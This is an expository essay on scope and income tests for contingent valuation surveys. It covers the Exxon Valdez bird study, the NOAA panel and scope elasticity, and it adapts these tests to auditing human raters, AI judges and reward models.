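The argument over scope began in 1984, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman presented a short telephone survey about lakes in Ontario. He argued that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes than to clean up those in one small area, and that their answers expressed an ideology rather than an economic value. He gave no statistical test. Carson later read the values off Kahneman's graph and found that willingness to pay was about 50 per cent higher for all the lakes than for those in the small area.

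The argument became much more heated after the Exxon Valdez spill. Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages based on a contingent valuation survey, so it hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to investigate the method. They published their report as *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). Kevin Boyle, of Bishop and Boyle, was on the team and wrote in a later foreword that Exxon did not influence the choice of topics, but that the team kept its questions simple because it might have to explain them to a judge or jury.

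Researchers asked shoppers in Atlanta malls what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds in the Rocky Mountain states. One group read that a programme would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000, which roughly spanned the range of bird deaths in real oil spills. Mean willingness to pay was $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency writing the rules for oil-spill damages, appointed a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to assess whether such surveys were good enough to use. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993), the panel called the bird result "very striking". They expected people to pay less for each additional bird, but found it hard to see how a consistent person could value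 the first 2,000 birds at a substantial sum and the next 198,000 at nothing.

Arrow and colleagues also noted that respondents may have thought the programmes were practically the same, because the questionnaire described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%". The panel still considered the result a serious problem. It reasoned that nobody can check these values against an outside measure, so internal consistency is the least one should ask for.

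The panel accepted that contingent valuation could give courts a reliable starting point for assessing damages. But it listed several faults that would make a survey "unreliable", including "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult", meaning the environmental damage (quoted in Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016, *On the adequacy of scope test results*). The panel did not say how much responsiveness would be adequate, and economists have argued about it ever since.

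### How often surveys pass

Carson, who had led the Alaskan survey, answered the critics by listing 31 studies in which separate samples of respondents placed significantly different values on different versions of a good. Nineteen of the studies concerned goods that people value largely without using, where critics expected the worst results. The two strongest examples were large surveys with face-to-face interviews and extensive visual aids. He found only a few studies that failed the scope test, and attributed their failure to small samples, badly designed questionnaires, doubts about whether the larger programme would work, and hurried interviews by telephone or in shopping malls.

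The list disproves the claim that respondents always ignore scope, but it doesn't give a pass rate. Carson included any study with at least one significant difference, using a lenient cutoff of p < 0.10, and some of these studies also failed other scope tests. In one, people would pay less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75 per cent of them. In three others, the result depended on how researchers asked about willingness to pay.

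Two of the 31 entries are Exxon-sponsored experiments that the original researchers had reported as failures. In both, the result depends heavily on the analysis. In the first, different samples valued protecting wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. The original test ignored the order of the sizes and found no significant difference (p = 0.42). Carson and a colleague fitted a line relating WTP to acreage and found a significant increase (p = 0.01). Their method seems reasonable, since the expected direction came from economic theory before anyone saw the data.

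In the second, Schkade and Payne asked 87 people to think aloud as they answered the bird questionnaire. Mean WTP was $84 for 2,000 birds, $62 for 20,000 and $122 for 200,000. Removing the largest response from each of the 2,000-bird and 200,000-bird groups changes the means to $54, $62 and $88, which increase with the number of birds, as expected. Carson also found a significant increase after converting WTP to logarithms, which reduces the influence of very large responses.

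This experiment was too small to provide strong evidence for or against sensitivity to scope. The first and third means had standard errors of $35 and $40, so their difference had a standard error of about $53. Even if people had been willing to pay twice as much for 200,000 birds as for 2,000, the difference would have been only 1.6 standard errors. The original bird study had much larger samples, and Carson conceded that it should probably count as evidence of insensitivity, although he had a low opinion of surveys in shopping malls.

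Carson and Czajkowski say that most later tests have also found sensitivity to scope. They report that failures tend to occur in surveys that deal with very small risks, ask for voluntary donations, or describe a programme that protects land for endangered species. In the last case, respondents who are told that a reserve will save two species may reasonably assume that it will also save everything else living there.

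Oil-spill surveys have a less encouraging record. Lopes and Kipperberg knew of three earlier ones with an external test, and only one had passed. Smith and Osborne (1996), in *Do contingent valuation estimates pass a "scope" test?*, proposed relying less on individual surveys and more on comparisons across many. They compared studies of visibility in national parks and found that WTP did vary with the size of the change.

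Prominent economists have drawn opposite conclusions from the same literature. Jerry Hausman, who edited the Exxon-sponsored research, reviewed a selection of studies in 2012 and called contingent valuation "hopeless", giving scope insensitivity as one of his three main reasons. The OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter of guidance on cost-benefit analysis, quotes his view that "no number is still better than a contingent valuation number". Carson and Czajkowski think the favourable verdict of 1997 has held up well.

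Carson and Hausman were partly answering different questions. Carson asked whether insensitivity to scope is unavoidable in these surveys, and a few dozen good surveys that pass a scope test are enough to show that it isn't. Hausman asked whether the resulting numbers are fit to use, which also depends on whether willingness to pay rises by a sensible amount as scope increases.

### Scope elasticity

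Scope elasticity measures the size of the response. It is the percentage change in WTP for a one per cent change in the amount of the good. An elasticity of 0 means that WTP ignores the amount, and an elasticity of 1 means that WTP rises in proportion to it. Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021), in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments*, give the usual formula for comparing two versions:

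scope elasticity = (change in WTP / average WTP) / (change in amount / average amount)

Suppose people would pay $40 to protect 100 kilometres of coast and $50 to protect 200 kilometres. WTP rises by $10 from an average of $45, or 22 per cent. The protected length rises by 100 kilometres from an average of 150, or 67 per cent. The elasticity of WTP with respect to length is 0.22 / 0.67, or about 0.33.

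This midpoint formula works well for a doubling but badly for very large increases. A percentage change measured against the average can never exceed 200 per cent, so a 50-fold increase counts as 192 per cent and a 1,000-fold increase as just under 200. The formula therefore makes people look more responsive than they are when the two amounts are very far apart. One alternative is to assume that elasticity is constant between the two amounts and calculate it as the logarithm of the ratio of the two WTPs divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the two amounts.

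The table compares the two calculations, using results that Carson and Lopes and Kipperberg report.

| Survey | Increase in amount | Mean WTP | Midpoint elasticity | Constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Atlanta malls | 100-fold | $80 to $88 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Birds, thinking aloud | 100-fold | $84 to $122 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| One wilderness area or all 57 | About 10-fold | $29 to $79 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
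| Lofoten oil spills | More than 50-fold | NOK 1,086 to 1,869 | 0.27 | At most 0.14 |

For Lofoten, the amount is the length of soiled coastline. The 50-fold figure is an inference from the published elasticity of 0.27. The formula gives that elasticity for these two willingness-to-pay values only if the largest spill soils more than 50 times as much coast as the smallest.

An elasticity of exactly 1 may come from the researcher's model. In discrete choice experiments, researchers often assume that every extra unit of a feature adds the same amount to a person's well-being. WTP must then rise in proportion to the quantity of the feature, whatever respondents think. Dugstad and colleagues found that four of the ten environmental studies they reviewed made this assumption throughout. In their own survey on renewable energy in Norway, they used more flexible models and found elasticities between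 0.13 and 0.58.

### Why theory predicts the direction but not the size

Economic theory implies that WTP should not fall when people get more of something they want, but it doesn't determine how much WTP should rise. Dugstad and colleagues cite a proof by the economists Amiran and Hagen that, under standard assumptions about preferences, the elasticity can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, however close to 0. It can exceed 1 if each additional unit matters more than the last.

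Satiation is one reason for a weak response. Lopes and Kipperberg describe a study of giant panda habitat in which people would pay 72 cents per hectare for the first five hectares, but almost nothing for another hectare once there were 200. A survey comparing 200 hectares with 400 would probably fail a scope test even if everyone reported their values accurately.

How much WTP rises with the amount of an environmental good also depends on how easily the good can replace things people buy. If a household would keep giving up ordinary consumption to get more of the good, its WTP will keep rising. If it can enjoy the good only together with something it buys, extra amounts may be worth nothing to it. For example, more fishing lakes are of little use to someone who can't afford more fishing trips.

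Budgets also limit the response, often more tightly than total income suggests, because rent and other bills are fixed in the short run. A household with $100 to spare might pay $60 for a small programme, but it can pay at most $100 for one ten times larger. The elasticity will therefore be low even if the household cares a great deal about the difference.

These explanations work less well for the birds. Respondents valued the first 2,000 birds at a mean of $80, or 4 cents each. The other 198,000 added $8, about a thousandth as much per bird. Arrow and colleagues accepted that the value of additional units may fall, but thought it usually unreasonable to assume that it falls very abruptly. If people thought saving 2,000 birds was enough, we would expect at least some of them to say that the larger programme was pointless.

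WTP can also vary little with scope because respondents do not believe the description. People often doubt that a government can deliver a very large programme, which may be why respondents valued saving all the horse farms less than saving three quarters of them. Powe and Bateman (2004), in *Investigating Insensitivity to Scope*, studied this problem by asking one sample about protecting a whole wetland and another about protecting part of it. They found mixed evidence of sensitivity and examined how realistic people thought each scheme was. In the Lofoten survey, the midpoint elasticity rose from 0.27 to 0.41 when the analysis allowed for how likely respondents thought each spill was.

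If a survey fails a scope test because respondents didn't believe it, the survey is still at fault, since it measured the value of something other than the programme it described. But researchers may be able to fix this by rewriting the questionnaire. Carson mentions a survey about toxins in fish that showed no response to scope in its pilot version and a clear response after the researchers made it easier to understand.

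### How much response is adequate

We cannot judge whether a response is adequate from its statistical significance, because significance depends on the number of respondents. Suppose WTP is $40 for one lake and $42 for ten, again with a standard deviation of $80. With 500 people in each sample, the difference is far from significant. With 20,000, it is clearly significant, yet people still value the other nine lakes together at only $2. The panel made much the same point when it clarified its report in 1994. It said "plausible" would have been a better word than "adequate", and that plausibility is a judgment call that depends on context.

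Desvousges, who had led the bird study, returned to the subject with Mathews and Train in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (2012). They found only three studies that let them judge the size of the response, and considered it too small in all three, including a 2009 study by Chapman and others that had passed the ordinary scope test. They argued that neither satiation nor substitution could explain such a small response, and called for wider use of adding-up tests, which compare the value of a whole with the values of its parts.

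Chapman and colleagues replied that the critics had misunderstood what their survey offered respondents. They argued that the critics' criteria could not be applied to their study, and did not defend the size of the response under those criteria. Researchers have to agree on what the larger version adds to the smaller one before they can say how much more it should be worth.

Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, proposed using scope elasticity instead. Researchers can calculate it from an ordinary scope test, whereas an adding-up test requires a more complicated survey. He simulated WTP under two simple assumptions about how it rises with the amount of the good. Dugstad and colleagues report that 95 per cent of the elasticities fell between 0.63 and 1.00 under one assumption, and between 0.18 and 0.97 under the other. Whitehead then calculated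 elasticities for several disputed studies, and all fell within the range suggested by the simulations.

This is a fairly weak standard, because the wider range excludes almost nothing but very small responses. Burrows and colleagues suggested minimum elasticities of 0.2 or 0.5 in 2017, but Dugstad and colleagues object that 0.2 has no clear basis in theory or evidence. Whether a result passes a fixed threshold can also depend on the formula used to calculate elasticity. The same Lofoten responses pass a threshold of 0.2 with the midpoint formula and fail it with a constant elasticity.

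Other choices also affect the results. Lopes and Kipperberg excluded a quarter of their respondents because of the reasons they gave for their votes, such as a belief that shipping companies should pay. Including them raises the p-value for the largest and smallest spills from 0.002 to 0.03. A method that makes no assumption about how WTP is distributed gives a midpoint elasticity of only 0.08. A single survey can therefore support elasticities from 0.08 to 0.41, so it is hard to take any precise threshold seriously. The dispute was still going when Whitehead (2024) defended himself against a list of 11 alleged mistakes.

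Extreme results are easier to judge. An elasticity of 0.02 over a 100-fold increase needs a very good explanation, and nobody seems to have offered one for the bird result that doesn't involve respondents misunderstanding or ignoring the number of birds. For results in the middle, researchers would do better to state before the survey how large a response they expect, and why, than to look for a suitable threshold afterwards.

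### Preferring the part to the whole

*Rethinking the scope test as a criterion for validity in contingent valuation* (Heberlein et al., 2005) argues that a survey can fail a scope test for reasons that fit both economics and social psychology, so a failure does not by itself make the survey invalid. For example, some people may really prefer the smaller version of a good.

Lopes and Kipperberg describe an example about wolves. Some respondents wanted more wolves and others did not, and a person's preference can reverse once the number passes a certain level. Someone might be glad to have a few packs in a remote forest but not want wolves near every farm. For this person a larger population is worse, so a lower willingness to pay (WTP) for it is correct. The sample's average WTP could stay the same as the number of wolves increases, even if every respondent had a clear and consistent view.

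In another example, about biodiversity, respondents knew more about the wildlife of two local counties than about that of a wider region, liked it more and had more experience of it. They also valued local biodiversity more highly. Their familiarity and liking make this easy to understand psychologically, but are a weaker defence of the survey. If the regional programme would protect the two counties just as well, it includes everything in the local programme and more, so it should be worth at least as much to anyone who does not object to protecting the rest. The preference makes sense if people suspect that a regional programme would spend less on their own counties, but then they are not valuing the programme that the survey described.

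Researchers can check whether respondents prefer the smaller version of a good by asking, after the valuation question, which version they would choose if both were free. They can then run the scope test only on people who choose the larger one. A flat result among people who wanted fewer wolves would be no cause for concern. If people who say they want more wolves would pay no more to have them, the reason might be satiation, a tight budget or doubts about the programme, but it could not be a preference for the smaller population.

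## Scope tests on judgments of AI answers

An auditor can create a scope test by making several copies of an answer, each with a different amount of damage. Raters should prefer the original more strongly as the damage increases. The auditor might vary the number of factual errors, the severity of a harmful instruction, or the share of the task left undone.

### Making versions that differ in one respect

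Suppose the prompt asks for a short history of the Panama Canal. The auditor writes a correct answer with at least eight checkable facts, then makes copies with one, two, four and eight of them wrong. Each copy keeps the errors from the one before and adds more, as the larger programme in a valuation survey usually contains the smaller one. The auditor should add the errors in a different order for different raters, because otherwise the one-error copy might always contain the worst error.

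The errors also need to be about equally serious. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people gave descriptions with a single error a score from 0 to 100. The estimated score was about 53 for a wrong age, 33 for a wrong colour and 25 for a wrong gender. A copy with one wrong gender could therefore look worse than a copy with two wrong ages. For a test of severity, *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) provides a nine-level scale, but a pilot study with human ratings reliably separated only six levels. The auditor should therefore leave wide gaps in severity between versions.

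Planting errors in an answer can accidentally change other features, such as its length. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) controls for length within each pair by adding a harmless statement to one answer wherever it adds a false or harmful one to the other. However, its answers contain one planted statement for every 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so answers with more errors are also longer. It would become a scope test if every answer were 8,000 tokens long and only the number of false statements varied. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) changes a drug dose in one step of a record and updates the final answer to match, so that the wrong dose doesn't also create a contradiction. It also includes 60 records with harmless edits, such as a trailing zero, to check that judges react to errors rather than to any change.

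In an external test, one group of raters compares the original with the one-error copy, and another group compares it with the eight-error copy. In an internal test, each rater makes all the comparisons, which makes the changes easy to spot. A good compromise is to show each rater all four levels of damage, each on a different prompt.

An AI model normally starts each request with no memory of earlier ones, so an auditor can run an external scope test on a single model. The format of the test also affects the model's answers. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), ratings followed the size of an outcome more evenly when a model received many outcomes together. This may partly reflect a tendency to spread ratings across the available scale.

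### A worked example

Suppose raters prefer the original to the copies with one, two, four and eight errors in 60, 69, 78 and 85 per cent of cases. Percentages are awkward for measuring how fast a preference grows, because they get squeezed together as they approach 100. Log-odds don't have this problem:

log-odds = ln(win rate / (1 − win rate))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two answers' scores. For one error, the log-odds are ln(0.60 / 0.40), or 0.41. The table compares these raters with a second, less sensitive group.

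| Errors in the copy | Sensitive raters: original wins | Score gap | Insensitive raters: original wins | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.80 | 71% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 78% | 1.27 | 69% | 0.80 |
| 8 | 85% | 1.73 | 70% | 0.85 |

For the sensitive raters, the score gap is about 4.3 times as large for eight errors as for one. A constant scope elasticity of 0.7, with the score gap in place of WTP, would give the same increase, since 8 to the power 0.7 is about 4.3. Reward scores have no natural zero, but ratios of gaps are still meaningful because two identical answers always have a gap of zero. The 0.7 is an average over this range. Going from one error to two nearly doubles the gap, while going from four to eight raises it by only 37 per cent.

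The insensitive raters have an elasticity of about zero, which means they register that an error exists but not how many there are. A reward model trained on their labels would give nearly the same score to an answer with one error as to an answer with eight, so it would not help avoid the worse one. The auditor can confirm this by showing raters the one-error and eight-error copies side by side. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the sensitive raters would prefer the one-error copy 79 per cent of the time, and the insensitive raters 50 per cent.

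A group elasticity of 0.7 may not be the elasticity of any individual rater. Suppose 28 per cent of raters always guess, and for the rest each error widens the gap by 0.55, which gives them an elasticity of 1. The original would then win 60, 68, 79 and 85 per cent of the time, almost exactly as in the table.

### Graded tests on human labels

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) ran an early test of this kind. They had GPT-4 write several answers of about 100 words to each of 40 general questions, with no errors, one minor factual error, about three minor errors or about three major ones. They also made 50-word versions and versions with poor English. Workers on a crowdsourcing site judged 5,280 pairs, 20 better-qualified annotators judged 200, and GPT-4 judged pairs too. Wu and Aji summarised the choices as Elo ratings, which are used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds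 of ten to one. The table gives the correct answer's lead over each flawed version and the win rate it implies.

| Flawed version | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minor error | 17 points (52%) | 25 points (54%) | 67 points (60%) |
| About three minor errors | 59 points (58%) | 138 points (69%) | 276 points (83%) |
| About three major errors | 66 points (59%) | 270 points (83%) | 621 points (97%) |

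The crowd workers responded a little to the number of errors and hardly to their severity. One answer with major errors recommended treating stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The experts' leads rise much more steeply, but they judged so few pairs that each lead has a standard error of about 85 points, by a rough calculation, and only the largest is clearly not due to chance. GPT-4 also wrote each version separately, so the versions differ in style as well as in errors.

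Wu and Aji then asked about accuracy alone. Crowd workers rated short answers with several major errors at 955 and correct short answers at 963, while experts rated them at 787 and 1,040. The crowd workers therefore seem to have missed the errors. If they had noticed them but cared more about other qualities, they should have rated the two kinds of answers further apart when asked only about accuracy.

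The shorter versions also make it possible to compare the effect of errors with that of length, which raters also want. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points with the crowd workers, nearly twice as much as three major errors did. With the experts, it lowered the score by 133 points, about as much as three minor errors did.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, graded overall quality instead of counting errors. They had an AI model write legal documents at three levels, called excellent, good and intermediate, by changing its instructions about depth, precision and four other qualities. Practising lawyers then compared the documents. In a subset of 300 comparisons, the excellent document beat the good one 64 per cent of the time and the intermediate one 74 per cent. The score gaps are 0.58 and 1.07, so a two-level difference produced nearly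 twice the gap of a one-level difference. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the two win rates differ by only about 1.9 standard errors, even before allowing for the judgments coming from just 12 lawyers.

Length explained much of the result. In the original comparisons, the better document was also the longer one 99.3 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the weaker documents to make them longer than the excellent ones, and asked the same lawyers to repeat the comparisons. The excellent document won only 45 per cent of the time against the good one and 43 per cent against the intermediate one.

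If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, averaging the two rounds cancels the effect of length and leaves win rates of 55 and 59 per cent. These are in the right order, but the remaining advantage across both comparisons is 7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 13.2. That interval is far too wide to establish that two steps count for more than one. The longer documents may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer them.

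The lawyers did not respond to how much longer a document was. The better document won 64, 67, 71 and 66 per cent of the time across the four quarters of pairs, ordered from the smallest difference in length to the largest. The lawyers seem to have noticed which document was longer but not by how much, so their judgments failed a scope test on length.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured willingness to pay with real money. In the experiment, 577 American adults were randomly assigned to watch an AI tool make one, three or five errors in ten attempts at drawing a diagram. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five, and both decreases were statistically significant.

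The test was external and people passed it, but their bids changed little. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, and cared only about average winnings, would bid 45, 35 or 25 cents. Bids should therefore have fallen by 20 cents between the extremes, but they fell by 6. The participants had seen a summary of the results, so they can't have just missed the errors. They may have been reluctant to conclude much from ten attempts, or expected their own prompts to work better or worse than the examples. The bids were also for a tool, and people may treat errors differently when they compare two answers.

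### Graded tests on AI judges and reward models

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) varied the share of code answers that contained a syntax error, one surplus bracket. As the share rose from zero to 60 per cent, the proportion of single answers that an AI judge passed fell from 84 to 69 per cent. It fell to 34 per cent when broken code received no credit, so the judge's pass rate dropped by less than a third as much as it should have. A more forgiving measure, which needs only one success in 32 attempts, barely moved and was still 92 per cent when every answer was broken. Some leniency is understandable because a programmer could remove a surplus bracket in seconds, but not if the judge is supposed to decide whether the code works.

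*Information Satisfaction* (2026) compares partial summaries with complete ones to test whether automatic measures respond to the share of a task completed. A measure passes if it moves in the expected direction at least half the time, and random scores would have about an even chance of passing. Prometheus-7B, an AI judge, still failed on every dimension. None of the measures that compare a summary with a reference text could reliably distinguish partial summaries from complete ones.

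*From Scores to Preferences* (2025) tested reward models for speech quality on pairs of recordings, sorted by the difference between their average human ratings. The models misranked at least 40 per cent of the closest pairs and made far fewer mistakes as the difference grew. Part of this improvement is to be expected, because when two average ratings are almost equal, the human order may itself be wrong.

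Nobody appears to have published a test of how a reward model's margins, the score gaps between answers, change as errors are added in steps. Margins from ordinary datasets can't replace such a test. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) applied an independent reward model to five public preference datasets. In four of them, it scored the chosen answer higher in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. Some of those datasets record only which answer won, so we can't tell whether a small margin is a mistake or correctly reflects two similar answers.

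A test with planted errors could also make reward models look better than they are. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models had more trouble with naturally occurring inaccurate answers than with answers from a model told to make subtle mistakes.

### Running the test on existing labels

An auditor who can count the errors in existing answers doesn't need any new labels. The auditor can take ordinary pairs and fit a logistic regression:

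log-odds of choosing A = a + b × (errors in B − errors in A) + c × (difference in length) + d × (difference in formatting)

If b is 0.3, each additional error in B raises the log-odds of choosing A by 0.3, for answers with the same length and formatting. A positive b shows that errors affect choices, but it is not evidence about scope, because the equation assumes that the eighth error counts as much as the first. The auditor should instead estimate separate effects for differences of 1, 2, 3–4, and 5 or more errors, and check whether the effects keep rising.

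In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) ran a similar analysis of about 115,000 votes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. An AI model scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and they held length, formatting and chatbot identity fixed. For a user with average tastes, an answer scored 10 beats a 9 in 53 per cent of cases, a 7 in 57 per cent, a 4 in 68 per cent and a 2 in 87 per cent.

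Users therefore responded to the amount of inaccuracy, most strongly when an answer was very bad and only weakly near the top of the accuracy scale. An answer one standard deviation longer than its competitor won 60 per cent of the time, about as often as an answer scoring 10 for accuracy beat one scoring 6.

Fradkin and colleagues required the estimated loss to grow as accuracy fell, so their results can't show that it does. The size of the loss is informative, because the votes determined how much it grew at each step, and that amount could have been close to zero. They also assumed that no user prefers inaccurate answers. Without that assumption, the model fitted the votes equally well with 10 per cent of users mildly preferring inaccurate answers.

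A regression of this kind has several weaknesses that a planted-error test avoids. Polish may raise both the votes an answer gets and the accuracy score the AI model gives it, which would make voters look more sensitive to accuracy than they are. A second model agreed with the first on whether accuracy was low, middling or high for 81 per cent of answers, but two models can share a bias. If a model is asked to count the errors, a number mentioned in the prompt can distort the count, as *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports.

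Length and formatting are hard to separate from each other, and harder still to separate from quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 comparisons from the French site Compar:IA and found that the estimated advantage of bold text fell from 20 to 11 per cent after controlling for length and language. Controlling for length can also remove real differences in quality, because a longer answer has more room for both useful information and errors. Where the better answer is nearly always the longer one, as in the legal documents, no regression can separate the effect of length from that of quality.

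### What one label hides

A rater who chooses the original over both the one-error copy and the eight-error copy gives the same label twice, whether they think the second copy is slightly worse than the first or much worse. Sensitivity to scope is therefore visible only across many raters. In the worked example, the original's share of the votes rose by 25 percentage points when the number of errors rose from one to eight.

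Pooling only works if some raters choose the damaged copy. If all raters read carefully and follow an instruction to pick the better answer, however small the difference, they will always choose the original. The auditor then can't tell from their labels whether, or how much, they care about the number of errors. The auditor could show them two damaged copies to check that they prefer the one with fewer errors. To learn how much they care, the auditor could add useful detail to the damaged copy and see how much it takes to change their choice.

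Some datasets also record how strong each preference is, such as "slightly better" or "much better", so a single rater can show sensitivity to scope. The auditor checks whether "much better" becomes more common as the errors increase. These labels carry information. In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, strong preferences were so much more stable than slight ones that the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several raters judge each pair. When all the other raters preferred the same answer, the remaining rater was 3.65 percentage points more likely to agree with them if their preference was strong.

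That difference is modest, and it doesn't show that the steps on the scale are equal. An ordered regression, which estimates how far apart the categories are, is therefore safer than coding the labels as 1, 2 and 3 and averaging them. Reward models can learn from strength labels in a similar way. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that this reduced wrong rankings on a benchmark from 433 to 282. Their average margin also fell from 3.8 to 0.5, though the margins are comparable only if both models score on the same scale.

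### Explaining flat and rising results

The height of a flat curve is a clue to its cause. If raters prefer the original nearly every time, however many errors the copy contains, they may be following an instruction to pick the better answer regardless of the margin, or they may be indifferent to further errors beyond some threshold. For example, medical advice with one dose ten times too high is already unusable, and seven more errors hardly make it worse. Raters who think this way should rate two damaged copies as equally bad, even if one has more errors.

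Neither explanation fits a curve that is flat at 70 per cent, because raters still chose the damaged copy 30 per cent of the time. Undetected errors are a more likely explanation. For example, 40 per cent of raters may know enough to spot even a single error while the rest guess. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators recognised errors less often as answers became more fluent and plausible. The most direct check is to ask raters to mark every mistake they find. Their written reasons can also help. About half of the reasons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contain words related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", but a rater can use such a word without having found the planted error.

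When raters give scores instead of choosing between answers, the limits of the scale can hide differences they notice. A rater who gives the one-error copy the lowest possible score can't score the eight-error copy any lower. The same can happen at the top of the scale. In *OSReward* (2026), AI judges graded how well a computer-using agent's actions matched its instructions, and gave the top rating almost regardless of what the agent had done. They were better at ranking the runs than at scoring them, so an auditor who sees scores bunched at one end should try comparisons before concluding that the judge can't tell the difference.

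A rising curve is also ambiguous. It could mean that raters care how many errors there are, or only that more errors give them more chances to notice one. Suppose a rater doesn't care about the number of errors, but has a 20 per cent chance of noticing each one, chooses the original after noticing any, and otherwise guesses. The original would win 60, 68, 80 and 92 per cent of the time against the copies with one, two, four and eight errors. The first three figures are very close to the worked example, and a few raters who never check anything would bring the last one closer to it.

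The auditor can separate the two cases by highlighting every error and asking raters to choose between the copy with two errors and the copy with eight. Raters who only care whether an answer is free of errors would split about evenly, while raters who care about the number of errors would choose the copy with two.

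## Regressions on income and the lack of a budget in preference labels

Researchers vary what people would get in a scope test and compare people with different incomes in an income test. Paying $60 for escort ships leaves a household $60 less for other things, which is usually a smaller sacrifice for a rich household than for a poor one. If respondents take the cost seriously, those with higher incomes should generally be willing to pay more.

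### The regression and the income elasticity

When respondents state an amount, researchers can fit a regression such as this one:

ln(WTP) = a + e × ln(income) + effects of controls

The controls are other things that might affect WTP, such as age, education and household size. The coefficient e is the income elasticity of WTP, the percentage change in WTP for a one per cent change in income. The survey passes if e is positive and statistically significant. With an elasticity of 0.4, doubling a household's income raises its WTP by about 32 per cent, say from $50 to $66. When the elasticity is below 1, as it is here, WTP falls as a share of income as income rises.

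When respondents vote at a stated cost, the equivalent regression is:

log-odds of voting yes = a − b × cost + c × ln(income) + effects of controls

Here the survey passes if c is positive. A household's WTP is the cost at which the log-odds are zero, and the income elasticity at that point is c / (b × WTP).

Some critics of contingent valuation expected the income elasticity of WTP to be above 1 because they thought of environmental protection as a luxury. Carson and Czajkowski see no good reason to think so. They also point out that economists define luxuries by the income elasticity of demand, which measures how much more of a good people buy as they get richer, but people don't choose how much of a public good to buy. The two elasticities can differ greatly in size and even in sign, and the one for WTP should usually be smaller. A negative coefficient on income therefore doesn't prove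 that a survey is bad. For example, richer households might reasonably pay less for a public park if they have large gardens.

### Income effects across surveys and within them

Jacobsen and Hanley (2008), in *Are there income effects on global willingness to pay for biodiversity conservation?*, collected 145 WTP estimates from 46 contingent valuation studies on six continents, all concerning species or habitats that people were thought to value largely without using. The income elasticity of WTP was 0.38, and it was the same when they replaced respondents' income with GDP per capita. But neither measure was significant once they added all their controls, and with only the two controls that mattered, both were significant only at the 10 per cent level.

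Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, assembled a much larger sample of 735 pairs of average income and average WTP from 396 studies. The studies covered many benefits of nature, including clean air, flood protection and recreation. Drupp and colleagues estimated an income elasticity of 0.59, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.72.

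That interval understates the uncertainty. The estimate from the same data is 0.38 with almost no controls. The 0.59 comes from a version of the paper dated November 2024. In June 2024, Drupp, Turk and colleagues reported 0.79 in *Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital*, using 861 pairs and a different model. In the November version, the elasticity is 0.82 in Europe and 0.28 in Asia, and it is not significant in North or South America. It is 1.91 for the highest-income quarter of the sample, though with a standard error of 0.54. The average elasticity is probably positive and below 1, but it would be unwise to judge any one survey against a figure of 0.6.

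These meta-analyses compare averages between surveys, whereas the validity test compares people within a survey, where the record is worse. Of the 145 estimates that Jacobsen and Hanley collected, 56 had a significant positive income effect, 39 had an insignificant one, and 50 had no reported result. Some of those 50 are probably failures too, since researchers often mention income only when it is significant. The pass rate is 39 per cent of all the estimates, or 59 per cent of those with a reported result. An earlier review by Schläpfer, which they cite, found a significant effect in 36 per cent of cases.

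### An island closed to visitors

Some economists suspect that income effects disappear when people value something they will never use. *Validity of CVM related to the type of environmental good* (Wierstra, Geurts and van der Veen, 2001) tested this idea in a 1995 survey of 832 Dutch adults using the contingent valuation method (CVM). Interviewers randomly assigned each person to one of three goods. Two of them, converting all Dutch farms to organic methods and strengthening the sea dikes, were useful to respondents themselves. The third was protecting Rottumeroog, an uninhabited island that is eroding into the sea and is closed to the public.

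| Good | Respondents | Income coefficient | Size of t-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic farming | 205 | 0.213 | 2.1 |
| Sea dikes | 402 | 0.291 | 4.7 |
| Rottumeroog | 225 | −0.105 | 1.2 |

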